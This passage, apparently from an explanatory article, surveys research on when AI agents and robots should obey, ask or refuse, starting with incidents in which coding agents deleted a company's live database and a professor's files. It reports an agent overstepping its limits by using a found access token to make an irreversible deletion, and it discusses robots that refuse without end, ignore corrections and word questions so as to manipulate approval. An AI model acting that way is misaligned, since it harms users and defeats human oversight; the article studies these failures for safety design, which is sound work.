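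The second deletion, on April 24, 2026, did more immediate damage. A coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the company that hosted the database, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix something unrelated, found an access token on the user's machine, and used it to send Railway a deletion request. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent as saying it guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy and didn't check. A language model's account of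 its reasons is weak evidence, but a mistake of this kind would defeat any rule that relies on the agent to recognise irreversible damage. The rule that the agent quoted also named only destructive version-control commands, which did not include this deletion request.

Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the data but later restored all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway's website already delayed database deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. The agent's request also made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

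That change protects customers even if an agent is wrong about what it is deleting, whether the deletion is reversible, or what the customer wants. But somebody still has to notice in time. If people have the same chance of noticing a wrong deletion in every hour, and take 16 hours on average, they will catch 95% of wrong deletions within 48 hours. If they take two days on average, they will catch only 63%, and with the earlier stakes the threshold would be 0.78 instead of 0.48.

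An agent can help people undo its mistakes by reporting them. In a later incident, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while checking page numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude left him a note listing what it had deleted and asking if he could restore the files from Dropbox. They were later recovered from there.

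### Orders that are irreversible

Obedience is not always the safe choice. If someone orders a robot to erase her photographs, obeying immediately is irreversible. The robot can instead make a reversible departure by hiding the photographs immediately and waiting two days to erase them. The measure that treats obedience as the baseline does not penalize this delay, because waiting preserves every option that immediate erasure would, plus the option of keeping the photographs.

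Suppose one such order in a hundred is a mistake that would lose 90, and the person notices 80% of these mistakes during the delay and cancels each at a loss of 5. The delay then saves about 0.7 per order, before counting any harm from waiting. Waiting to erase photographs usually just takes up some storage space. Waiting to wipe a stolen phone could do far more than 0.7 in harm, because the thief might read everything on it in the meantime. The robot also has to tell her that it hasn't erased anything yet, or she may act as if the data were gone.

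Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a man has told his household robot never to enter the bathroom, but it hears a fall behind the locked door and he doesn't answer. A rule that permits only reversible departures would keep the robot outside because it would have to break the lock, even though a ten-minute wait could do him permanent harm if he is unconscious. Using the threshold formula works better here. If a needed rescue gains 1,000 and a needless one loses 5, the robot should go in if it thinks there is even a 0.5% chance that he needs help. When there is more time, it could leave an irreversible choice to a human mentor.

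Penalties for changing the world don't solve this problem. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, blocking a pallet that is already on its way to a person counts as a fault, because the robot should not interfere with processes that other people have started. That makes sense for a delivery, but if the pallet were about to crush the person, stopping it would also be a large change compared with doing nothing, and might incur a large penalty. The robot would act only if its reward for the rescue outweighed that penalty, so the designer would need to have foreseen that rescues matter.

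### Refusals that add up

A refusal seems like the most reversible departure, since nothing has happened and the person can give another order. A robot that is allowed any reversible departure can therefore keep refusing forever. In Hornig and Mirsky's guide-dog game, repeated refusals can block a person's goal even when each one is justified.

In the game's safety traps, no action reaches the goal, and every harmless action leads to another state in the same trap. The leader therefore can never reach the goal safely from a trap, even though the follower is right to block every harmful proposal she makes.

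Their result, that the pair reaches the goal under optimal play whenever a safe route exists, depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the follower always knows which actions are harmful, that a refusal leaves the state unchanged, that nothing else in the world changes, and that delay does no harm. If delay can do harm, individually harmless refusals can add up to a serious loss. For example, if someone has half an hour to catch a train and her robot spends five minutes on each of six routes before rejecting it, she misses the train.

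Hornig and Mirsky also warn that safety traps are especially dangerous if the follower makes mistakes. A follower that blocks 99% of harmful proposals has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in a hundred.

Even with all of these assumptions, the result seems doubtful. The follower scores 1 for blocking a harmful action, −1 for blocking a harmless one, and nothing for reaching the goal. When the leader is one step from the goal, she knows which action reaches it and can keep proposing that action until the follower allows it. She can't do this from further away. If nine of her ten options are harmful and she picks at random, a follower that blocks everything scores 0.8 per proposal on average for as long as the game lasts. A follower that lets the harmless action through scores only about 9 in total before she moves on, so in a long game the follower scores higher by keeping her where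 she is.

Hornig and Mirsky see it as an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, because it can then focus on safety without knowing the goal. But a robot rewarded only for preventing harm has no incentive to help the person get anywhere, and may earn more reward by keeping her near danger. A designer could penalize the robot for each delay, or give it a budget of refusals like the budgets for overrides. In the game, the follower can only block or allow a proposal, but a real robot could also tell the person, after two or three refusals, that it sees no safe way forward from where she is.

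## Asking instead of disobeying: what a question is worth

Alice's software assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. It doesn't know what the booking would be worth to her, and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Rob can also propose the booking and let Alice decide. There is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, and if she does, it is worth 30 on average, so proposing it is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding bookings she wouldn't like. The example is Stuart Russell's, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses it to examine when a robot like Rob would prefer not to ask.

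Rob is asking for permission. A robot that has received an order can speak up in three ways:

- It can ask what the person meant: "Portland in Oregon or Portland in Maine?"
- It can ask permission to depart from the order: "The later flight is cheaper. Shall I book that one instead?"
- It can carry out the order and report a concern: "I've booked the early flight, but the later one is cheaper, and you can switch for free until tomorrow."

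Asking what someone wants can be worth more than asking permission for a particular change. Suppose a person orders the middle one of three actions. The robot knows that one of the outer two is better for her by 4 than the one she ordered and the other is worse by 4, but it doesn't know which is which. If it proposes one of them, she accepts half the time, so she gains 2 on average. If it asks which of the two she prefers, she gains 4.

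An open question can also reveal something the robot's model leaves out. If the robot proposes a later flight, a traveller may just say no. If it asks why she wants the early one, she may mention that her daughter is on it. The robot's model may have no feature for that, but the robot doesn't need one to carry out her order.

Like orders, answers can leave the size of a gain or loss unknown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a robot that learns how much butter someone likes in her risotto from comparisons between two recipes at a time. After 30 comparisons, the robot ranks the recipes as she does but still doesn't know how much better one is than another.

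### Permission and the off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot that lets the person decide whether to switch it off is in effect asking her permission for an action worth $U$ to her. For a robot with an order, obeying takes the place of switching off, since both score 0. Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that she approves an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of proposing minus the value of its best alternative:

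$$W=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

A rational person approves whenever $U$ is at least 0 and refuses otherwise. Compared with acting at once, proposing then avoids every bad outcome and keeps every good one. Compared with doing nothing, it adds every good outcome and no bad ones. The incentive is the smaller of these two improvements:

$$W=\min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\big\}$$

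For the hotel, the two improvements are 18 and 8, so the incentive is 8, the smaller of the two. Neither improvement can be negative if the person is rational, so proposing is never worse, however confident the robot is. If Rob thought the hotel was worth between −10 and 90, booking at once would be worth 40 and proposing it would be worth 40.5.

The result holds only if Alice's answer depends on $U$. If she tossed a coin to decide, proposing the first hotel would be worth 5, half the value of booking it. *The Off-Switch Game* compares that case to lightning striking the robot, because a shutdown unrelated to what is good for her gives the robot no information about it. The robot must also be unsure of $U$, or it has no reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same condition with a different model of human error, in which people have trouble telling apart options of similar value.

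Real people make mistakes, and the paper models them with the same kind of noise as the orders in Milli and colleagues' work:

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

$$W=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the robot has to learn. The slope $\pi'(U)$ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value, so its average measures how responsive she is to what is good for her. Together they give the benefit of consulting her. $C$ is the event that she corrects the robot by deciding against its best guess. The product $|\mu|P(C)$ would be the robot's expected loss if those corrections were unrelated to $U$.

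Here is what the formula gives for a hotel with an average value of 10:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Her noise level | Benefit of consulting her | Expected loss from corrections | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 50 | 4.1 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.8 | −2.3 |

An unsure robot can tolerate a lot of human error before asking becomes worse than booking. At a noise level of 50, she would turn down a hotel worth 50 to her 27% of the time, and asking is still only slightly worse than booking. The last row describes a robot that is already fairly sure. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and letting the toddler switch it off is unlikely to improve the outcome.

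A designer could make the robot ask more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but the robot might then ask even when asking results in a loss. Suppose the true standard deviation is 5, as in the last row, but the designer programs the robot with a value of 30. The robot then calculates that asking will gain 6.0, when it actually loses 2.3.

The paper simulates a related case where the robot gets a noisy signal of what a customer wants and the designer makes it treat the signal as noisier than it is. This increases the robot's incentive to wait, but once its uncertainty exceeds the correct level, it becomes less valuable to the customer because it ignores good information. The drop is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot that is unsure about everything can't work out which action to propose.

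### How accurate the answers have to be

In the decision between the ordered action A and the alternative B, suppose that a right override gains 10, a wrong one loses 90, and the robot thinks B is better with probability 0.6. Overriding is worth −30 and obeying is worth 0. If a question costs 1 and the person always answers correctly, asking is worth 5. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction $e$ of the time, it is worth

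$$p(1-e)g-(1-p)e\,l-1=5-42e$$

At an error rate of 10%, this is 0.8. Above about 12%, obeying without asking is better. Above about 14%, the question is useless even if asking has no downside, because a yes no longer raises the robot's confidence in B to the 90% that these stakes require.

More accurate answers widen the range of $p$ over which the robot should ask. If every answer is correct, asking is best when $p$ is between 10% and 99%. If 10% of answers are wrong, that range shrinks to between 56% and 98%.

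A wrong yes and a wrong no can do very different amounts of harm. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) replace the normal distribution and the noise formula with any belief about the action's value and any pattern of human error. The value of asking then depends on five numbers: how likely the action is to be good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. In the example, a wrong no forgoes a gain of 10, and a wrong yes loses 90. If the person rejects 20% of good actions and approves 2% of bad ones, asking is worth 3.1. If the two rates are swapped, it is worth −2.3. A robot facing these stakes should therefore treat silence as a no, whereas "I'll book the later flight unless you object" treats it as a yes.

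Wrong refusals matter more when the robot is already confident that an action is good. In Neth's example of the hotel worth between −10 and 90, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking, so Rob does better by booking without asking if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answer might mislead because Rob mishears it or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. The error rate at which the robot should stop asking falls as its confidence rises.

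A robot should always welcome an answer if it can ignore one that it doesn't trust, but Neth points out that a robot which does this is listening without deferring. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer, provided that it can then do as it likes. It will book the hotel even if she says no, because it will attribute her refusal to error. Asking permission protects Alice only if Rob has to accept her answer, and Rob expects to lose by accepting it.

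Neth accepts that Rob is right to book if Rob's prior is reasonable, since the hotel probably is good for her. But the hope behind the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't need to describe human preferences correctly in advance, because the robot would let people correct it. If people can give misleading answers, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and a good prior is presumably as hard to write as a good reward function. Russell gives the example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that was sure enough that such a plan was good, and doubtful enough about people's answers, would carry it out without asking.

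Neth also doubts that every robot would want the information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally turn down free evidence because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic robot should be less than certain that it will update this way. These are reasons to doubt a proof that robots will always defer, but they don't show how often real robots would fail to defer.

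### Requiring permission for every departure

A designer can ban overrides, so that the robot must get permission or obey, and thereby avoid relying on its willingness to ask. The table shows the loss per order from such a ban, with stakes of 10 and 90, a loss of 1 per question, and the robot's stated confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last two columns are for a robot whose confidence carries no information, because its alternatives are right 40% of the time whatever confidence it states.

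| Policy | Accurate robot, perfect answers | Accurate robot, 10% of answers wrong | Uninformative confidence, perfect answers | Uninformative confidence, 10% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override at 90% confidence, never ask | 0.50 | 0.50 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| Ask, override or obey, whichever the robot expects to be best | 4.06 | 1.80 | 2.11 | −2.40 |
| Ask or obey, never override | 4.05 | 1.78 | 2.70 | −1.24 |

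The accurate robot loses at most about 1% of the benefit when overrides are banned, because it would override only in the few cases where it is almost certain, and it can ask in those cases instead. The ban prevents the other robot's worst mistakes. Even a robot that has no idea how reliable it is can be useful if it gets good answers, whereas no confidence threshold made such a robot useful.

The ban also protects the traveller who has a hidden reason to fly early. Her robot is certain she has made a mistake, so it would ask her only if it had to, and asking gives her the chance to say no.

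These figures depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that every question carries a penalty of 1, however many the robot asks. With perfect answers, the robot in the last row asks about 90% of orders, and few people would put up with that or go on answering carefully. The second is that she can answer in time, which an unconscious pilot or a man who has collapsed behind a locked door can't do.

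A robot can avoid the wait by complying and reporting its concern. Suppose it books the early flight and sends the traveller a note about the later one. She reads the note in time 80% of the time, always judges correctly, and loses 2 if she switches. With the same stakes and a 60% chance that the later flight is better, the note is worth about 2.8 after subtracting 1 for reading it. Asking first is worth 5, but if the fare rose by 4 while the robot waited for her answer, asking would be worth only 1. A note is little use when the order is irreversible, because she would read it too late to act.

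### Answers that repeat the mistake, and questions that cause one

Whatever made her give a bad order would often also make her answer wrongly, though the analysis so far has treated the two errors as unrelated. Suppose the traveller ordered the early flight because she wrongly thinks the later one is full. If the robot asks whether she is sure, she will say yes.

If half of her mistaken orders are slips, which she corrects when asked, and the other half are based on false beliefs, so that she repeats them, asking is worth 2 instead of 5. Repeating a mistaken order is fairly harmless, because she gets what she ordered and loses only the trouble of answering. A better question includes the fact she is missing: "There are seats on the later flight. Do you still want the early one?"

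Repeated answers do more damage if the robot learns from them. In the first flight example, the traveller's order left the robot 77% sure that she preferred the later flight. If it asks her to confirm and treats her yes as a new order, its confidence falls to 55%, and a second confirmation lowers it to 31%. The same false belief produced her order and both confirmations, so the confirmations gave the robot almost no new evidence, yet repeating the question can lead it to share her mistake.

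The wording of a question can also cause a mistake. Suppose the robot says that most people choose the later flight, and this leads the traveller to accept a fifth of the proposals she would otherwise have refused. Even if all her other answers are right, asking is now worth −2.2, which is worse than obeying. The robot may not detect the problem, because it sees her accepting more of its proposals. If it is rewarded for her approval, it has an incentive to use this wording.

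Neth notes that the argument for free information assumes that asking doesn't change a person's preferences. But a proposal might change them, and the robot could have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. If the robot persuades the person in this way, their right to refuse doesn't help them.

### Asking when a mistake is irreparable

A person answering questions about her own flight is the authority on what she wants. In surgery or driving, the robot may need an expert who knows which actions are safe. Researchers call this person a mentor. When the robot asks for help, the mentor shows it what they would do in that situation. The aim is for the robot to ask less often as it learns, but a single mistake may be catastrophic.

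Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether this is possible. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the robot tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the robot's. The robot never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers, so the model suits a robot that takes orders and never sees how valuable those orders were.

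The first result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means the robot is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. With a million decisions, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, the robot can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it gets about 450,000 decisions wrong. Because the sections are so small, a wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 of them the robot's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

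The second result is positive, and it applies if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no single mistake is a disaster. The robot asks questions at random and uses the answers to update a weight for each candidate policy. Before it takes an action, it also looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks if there isn't one. Learning makes mistakes rare, while checking for a similar situation keeps each mistake small. As $T$ grows, both regret and the share of steps on which the robot asks go to zero.

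*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to robots that must also get something done. A robot could avoid many catastrophes by achieving nothing, so the new model adds a reward, and the robot's actions now affect which situations it meets later. In one example, the robot must choose between two unmarked actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't work out which is which by reasoning, and it can't safely try either one, but it can find out by asking the mentor once. The paper proves that the robot's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the rate of asking still goes to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no chance to start over.

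Both guarantees need strong assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. A spot of 3 mm on an X-ray and one of 3.1 mm should call for much the same treatment.
- The robot must measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising when it is somewhere unfamiliar.
- The robot must know the class of policies that contains the mentor's.
- The mentor must always be available, follow one fixed policy, and be safe. The robot learns to do about as well as the mentor, so if the mentor is reckless, the guarantee is worth little.

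The rate of asking can also fall very slowly. In the 2025 version, the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore the constants, a robot asks on about 3% of a million steps when $n = 1$ and on more than half of them when $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting the robot with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

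The similarity check can also fail when a relevant feature is missing. A robot with no feature for babies can't tell a room with a newborn from an empty one, so it has no reason to ask.

### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a robot to hand over control by making it averse to risking a good position. The real rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the robot believes they could fall as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

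The robot normally takes whichever action it expects to bring the most reward. It hands control to a mentor when the best future it can predict has a value of −1 or less. A $2/(L+1)$ chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to trigger this, even if the robot would otherwise receive the highest possible reward. With $L=99$, that is a 2% chance. The robot also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn good strategies from its mentors.

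Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over time, a robot with this design does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that if $L$ is large enough, the robot's own reward-seeking policy will never bring about any event that a short computer program could recognise, unless a mentor has already done so. This is because the robot considers every environment that a program could describe, including ones in which the event leads to permanent disaster, and it can't rule those out until the event has happened. The required $L$ doubles with every extra bit in the program that describes the event, so protection against complicated events needs an enormous $L$, which makes the robot very timid.

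The random handovers become rare only slowly. With the schedule in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 25% of the time around the billionth.

The robot has other limits. No computer can run it exactly as defined. The robot treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors couldn't. The design also requires that the mentors never cause the bad event themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the robot might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

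### When the person also has to decide whether to look

A question is wasted if nobody pays attention to it. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, therefore treat the person's attention as a choice too. At each step, the robot decides whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously decides whether to trust or oversee it. If the robot asks and she is overseeing, she can replace its action or shut it down. In every other case, the robot does what it had planned, so she can't stop a robot that doesn't ask, even if she is overseeing it.

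Their main theorem is that if a robot benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch can't make the person worse off. The theorem requires a potential game, in which a change in either player's behaviour changes that player's payoff and a single shared score by the same amount. It also requires that the person get no separate benefit from the questions themselves.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the robot and the person the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, since whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as a specification for designers to meet. If the payoffs of the robot and the person differ by up to $\delta$, a weaker version of the theorem holds, in which the person is sure to benefit only if the robot gains more than $2\delta$ by acting.

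The shared reward in their experiments subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe way of playing exists, one of the safe ways uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the oversight further on their own while staying safe. If each correction reduces the robot's long-run performance on its original task by at most $\varepsilon$, the total reduction is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total could be as large as $100\varepsilon$.

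They first tested this in a grid where a robot had learned an efficient route before they put lava across it in three places. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random safe moves. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. By a rough calculation, asking is therefore worthwhile when the risk of stepping into lava exceeds 0.4%. The robot and the simulated person learned separately, and unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. Both ended up intervening on 28% of steps, and the robot still reached the goal.

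The second test used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions. In one, the robot was told to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange, but not what to buy or how much. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the robot and the person. On tasks they hadn't been trained on, the robot asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The simulated person oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

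The models therefore learned to tell risky steps from safe ones and to coordinate without communicating. But the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance for scoring, and oversight at those steps always led to a safe result. A real person might be busy or approve the wrong trade. The shared reward also covers only the dangers its designer listed. If the traveller's reason for flying early isn't among them, a robot trained this way learns to treat booking her a later flight as a safe step, where asking only lowers its reward.

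## Robots and software agents that choose between acting, asking and refusing

A robot that takes orders in ordinary language first has to work out what they mean. If someone says "bring me the mug" in a kitchen with two mugs, she hasn't specified which one she wants, and a language model can write a sensible plan for fetching either.

KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), is an early method for deciding when such a robot should ask. The language model proposes several candidate actions, and a statistical technique called conformal prediction discards the unlikely ones. To set the cutoff for discarding, the designer collects tasks for which she knows the right action and finds a score that the right action passes in, say, 90% of them. In a new task, the robot keeps every action that passes the cutoff. If exactly one remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

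The method guarantees that the remaining set contains the right action at the chosen rate, and keeps the sets small on average so that the robot asks less. But the guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, so that shuffling the two together would make no difference. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) points out that the guarantee therefore no longer holds when the domain changes.

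The 90% is also an average over all tasks, including those where the robot gets help. Suppose the robot asks for help with half of its tasks, and the right action is always among the options when it asks. All the misses then fall in the other half, so the robot fails at 20% of the tasks it does alone. Every miss counts the same under the guarantee, whether the robot fetches the wrong mug or puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

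### Pricing each mistake in advance

CATWAY, Derner's own method, gives each kind of mistake its own loss and adds refusal as a third choice. It distinguishes four conditions that an instruction can be in:

- Clear: the robot can and may carry it out, and it has one sensible reading.
- Ambiguous: it has several readings that lead to different actions. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the robot has three kinds of bolt.
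- Infeasible: it needs an object, a place or an ability that the robot lacks.
- Unsafe: it breaks a safety rule, or the person giving it has no authority to do so.

The robot should execute clear instructions, ask about ambiguous ones and refuse the rest. Derner sets these losses for each combination:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
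| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers express an operator's priorities and are not measurements. The robot estimates the probability of each condition and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. If it knows that an instruction is either clear, with probability $p$, or unsafe, then executing it has an expected loss of $20(1-p)$ and asking has one of $p+2(1-p)$. Executing is better when

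$$p>\frac{18}{19}\approx 94.7\%$$

The robot refuses when $p$ is below 40%, and asks in between. If the choice is between clear and ambiguous, it needs only 83% confidence to execute, and it never refuses, because asking always loses less. With all four conditions in play, it executes when

$$p_{\text{clear}}>5\,p_{\text{ambiguous}}+2\,p_{\text{infeasible}}+18\,p_{\text{unsafe}}$$

A robot that can ask needs to be more confident before it acts. Suppose it estimates that an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe. Executing the instruction has an expected loss of 2, refusing 3.6 and asking 1.1, so the robot asks. If it couldn't ask, it would execute the instruction, because it would need to be only 83% confident that the instruction was clear, instead of 94.7%.

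That lower threshold returns once the person has replied, because CATWAY allows only one question. If she answers "Yes, go ahead" and the robot is still 90% sure, it will carry out an instruction it had just considered too risky. Derner allows for this by setting the penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction at 2 instead of 1. The extra 1 corresponds to a one-in-twenty chance that the robot executes the instruction after the person insists.

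An operator who is more worried about accidents can raise the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100. This raises the threshold between clear and unsafe to 99%, and the robot then asks more questions but doesn't refuse more often.

### Getting the probabilities from a language model

CATWAY calculates its probabilities from eleven answers by the language model. Ten are votes on which of the four conditions the instruction is in, and the eleventh rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turns the votes and ratings into probabilities. Derner fitted it to 432 labelled household instructions and left it unchanged for all the tests.

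The tests used three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. Derner compared CATWAY with a direct prompt that told the model to choose between executing, asking and refusing, a second prompt that also stated the losses, and an agent that simply wrote a plan. Derner also compared it with a rule like KnowNo's, applied to the ten votes. The table shows the average loss per instruction across the six model versions.

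| Method | Household | New domains | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| KnowNo-style rule on the votes | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Agent that writes a plan | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

The new domains were a factory assembly cell and an indoor delivery robot. TRUST-NAV is a set of smart-home navigation instructions by other researchers.

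For comparison, a robot that obeyed all 441 household test instructions would lose 5.85 per instruction, one that refused them all would lose 2.25, and one that always asked would lose 1.02. The direct prompt is therefore only a little better than asking every time.

CATWAY was significantly better than the two prompts and the plan-writing agent in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 in the new domains and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly worse. Outside the household, it significantly beat the loss-stating prompt for only two of the six versions, and the KnowNo-style rule did about as well as CATWAY. A designer who can't generate eleven answers per decision could reasonably start by telling the model how large a loss each mistake would cause, especially if the model reasons before it answers.

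The household tests and the new domains included 142 unsafe instructions. With CATWAY, none of the models executed any of them, even after a scripted person insisted. With the prompt that states the losses, the models executed five in total, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with no failures in 142 instructions, the true failure rate for a single version of a model could be as high as about 2%.

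CATWAY's caution also led to needless questions and refusals. It executed 72% of the clear household instructions immediately, compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

### When ten votes count as one

The ratings matter because the ten votes are usually unanimous. Depending on the version of the model, they all agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting. A designer who relies on votes alone has to decide how much probability a unanimous vote leaves for the conditions that nobody voted for. The usual method adds a small number $\nu$ to every count, so after ten votes for "clear" the probabilities are

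$$p_{\text{clear}}=\frac{10+\nu}{10+4\nu},\qquad p_{\text{each other}}=\frac{\nu}{10+4\nu}$$

With Derner's losses, the robot executes the instruction only if $10+\nu>25\nu$, that is, only if $\nu<5/12$. The fitted value was above 5/12 for two of the six versions, and with those two, a robot using votes alone never carried out a clear instruction in any test. On TRUST-NAV it lost 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for CATWAY with the same models.

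For one of the two, Gemma without reasoning, asking every time was defensible on the household test, where 38 of its 199 unanimous votes for "clear" were wrong. In the new domains, all 42 such votes were right, so every question was unnecessary. The failure also depended on a small difference in $\nu$. If the fitted value had been one step lower on the grid Derner tried, the loss on TRUST-NAV would have been 0.11 instead of 0.49.

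A confidence threshold is useful only if confidence scores vary between instructions. If nearly every instruction gets the same score, the threshold either stops them all or lets them all through, and a threshold chosen with data from one setting may fall on the wrong side of that score in another. Adding the ratings gave the robot a finer scale and removed this failure in every test.

The study tested decisions about written descriptions, not the actions of a physical robot. People's replies were also scripted, while real replies can be vague or wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the instructions for the new domains, which might favour the Claude model, although Derner checked them blind and nearly always agreed with the intended labels.

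CATWAY's four conditions also leave out orders like those Milli and colleagues studied, which are clear, feasible and safe but don't serve the person who gave them. A robot using CATWAY would book the traveller's early flight without asking. A designer could add "mistaken" as a fifth condition, with its own column of losses, but to estimate the probability that an order is mistaken, the robot would need a model of what the traveller wants.

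### How people judge a robot that refuses

CATWAY gives a penalty of 4 for refusing a clear instruction, but the harm from a refusal also depends on how people react to it. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, in which the robot's choices affect a simulated person's trust and mood as well as her safety.

At each step, the simulated person gives a command and the robot gets a noisy estimate of the command's risk. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative or refuse. It can refuse plainly, with an explanation, with an explanation and some empathy, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion. Asking a clarifying question halves the noise in the next risk estimate. Harm lowers the person's trust, while safe outcomes and explanations raise it.

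A robot that always complied caused harm on 70% of risky commands. One that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 26%, and one trained by reinforcement learning caused harm on 0.5%. But the trained robot refused 19 times per episode, compared with 11 for the fixed-threshold robot, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78% compared with 91%).

Kuzmenko and Shvai then trained robots by four methods and tested them with familiar simulated people, and again with unfamiliar ones, extra noise and other disturbances. In the easier test, robots trained by each method caused harm on less than 2% of risky commands. In the harder test the rate rose to between 8% and 11%, although the robots refused nearly twice as often. One of the methods forbids the robot to comply when the risk is high. Robots trained this way still caused harm on 1.3% of risky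 commands in the easier test and 8.3% in the harder one, although Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their abstract that the method eliminates unsafe compliance.

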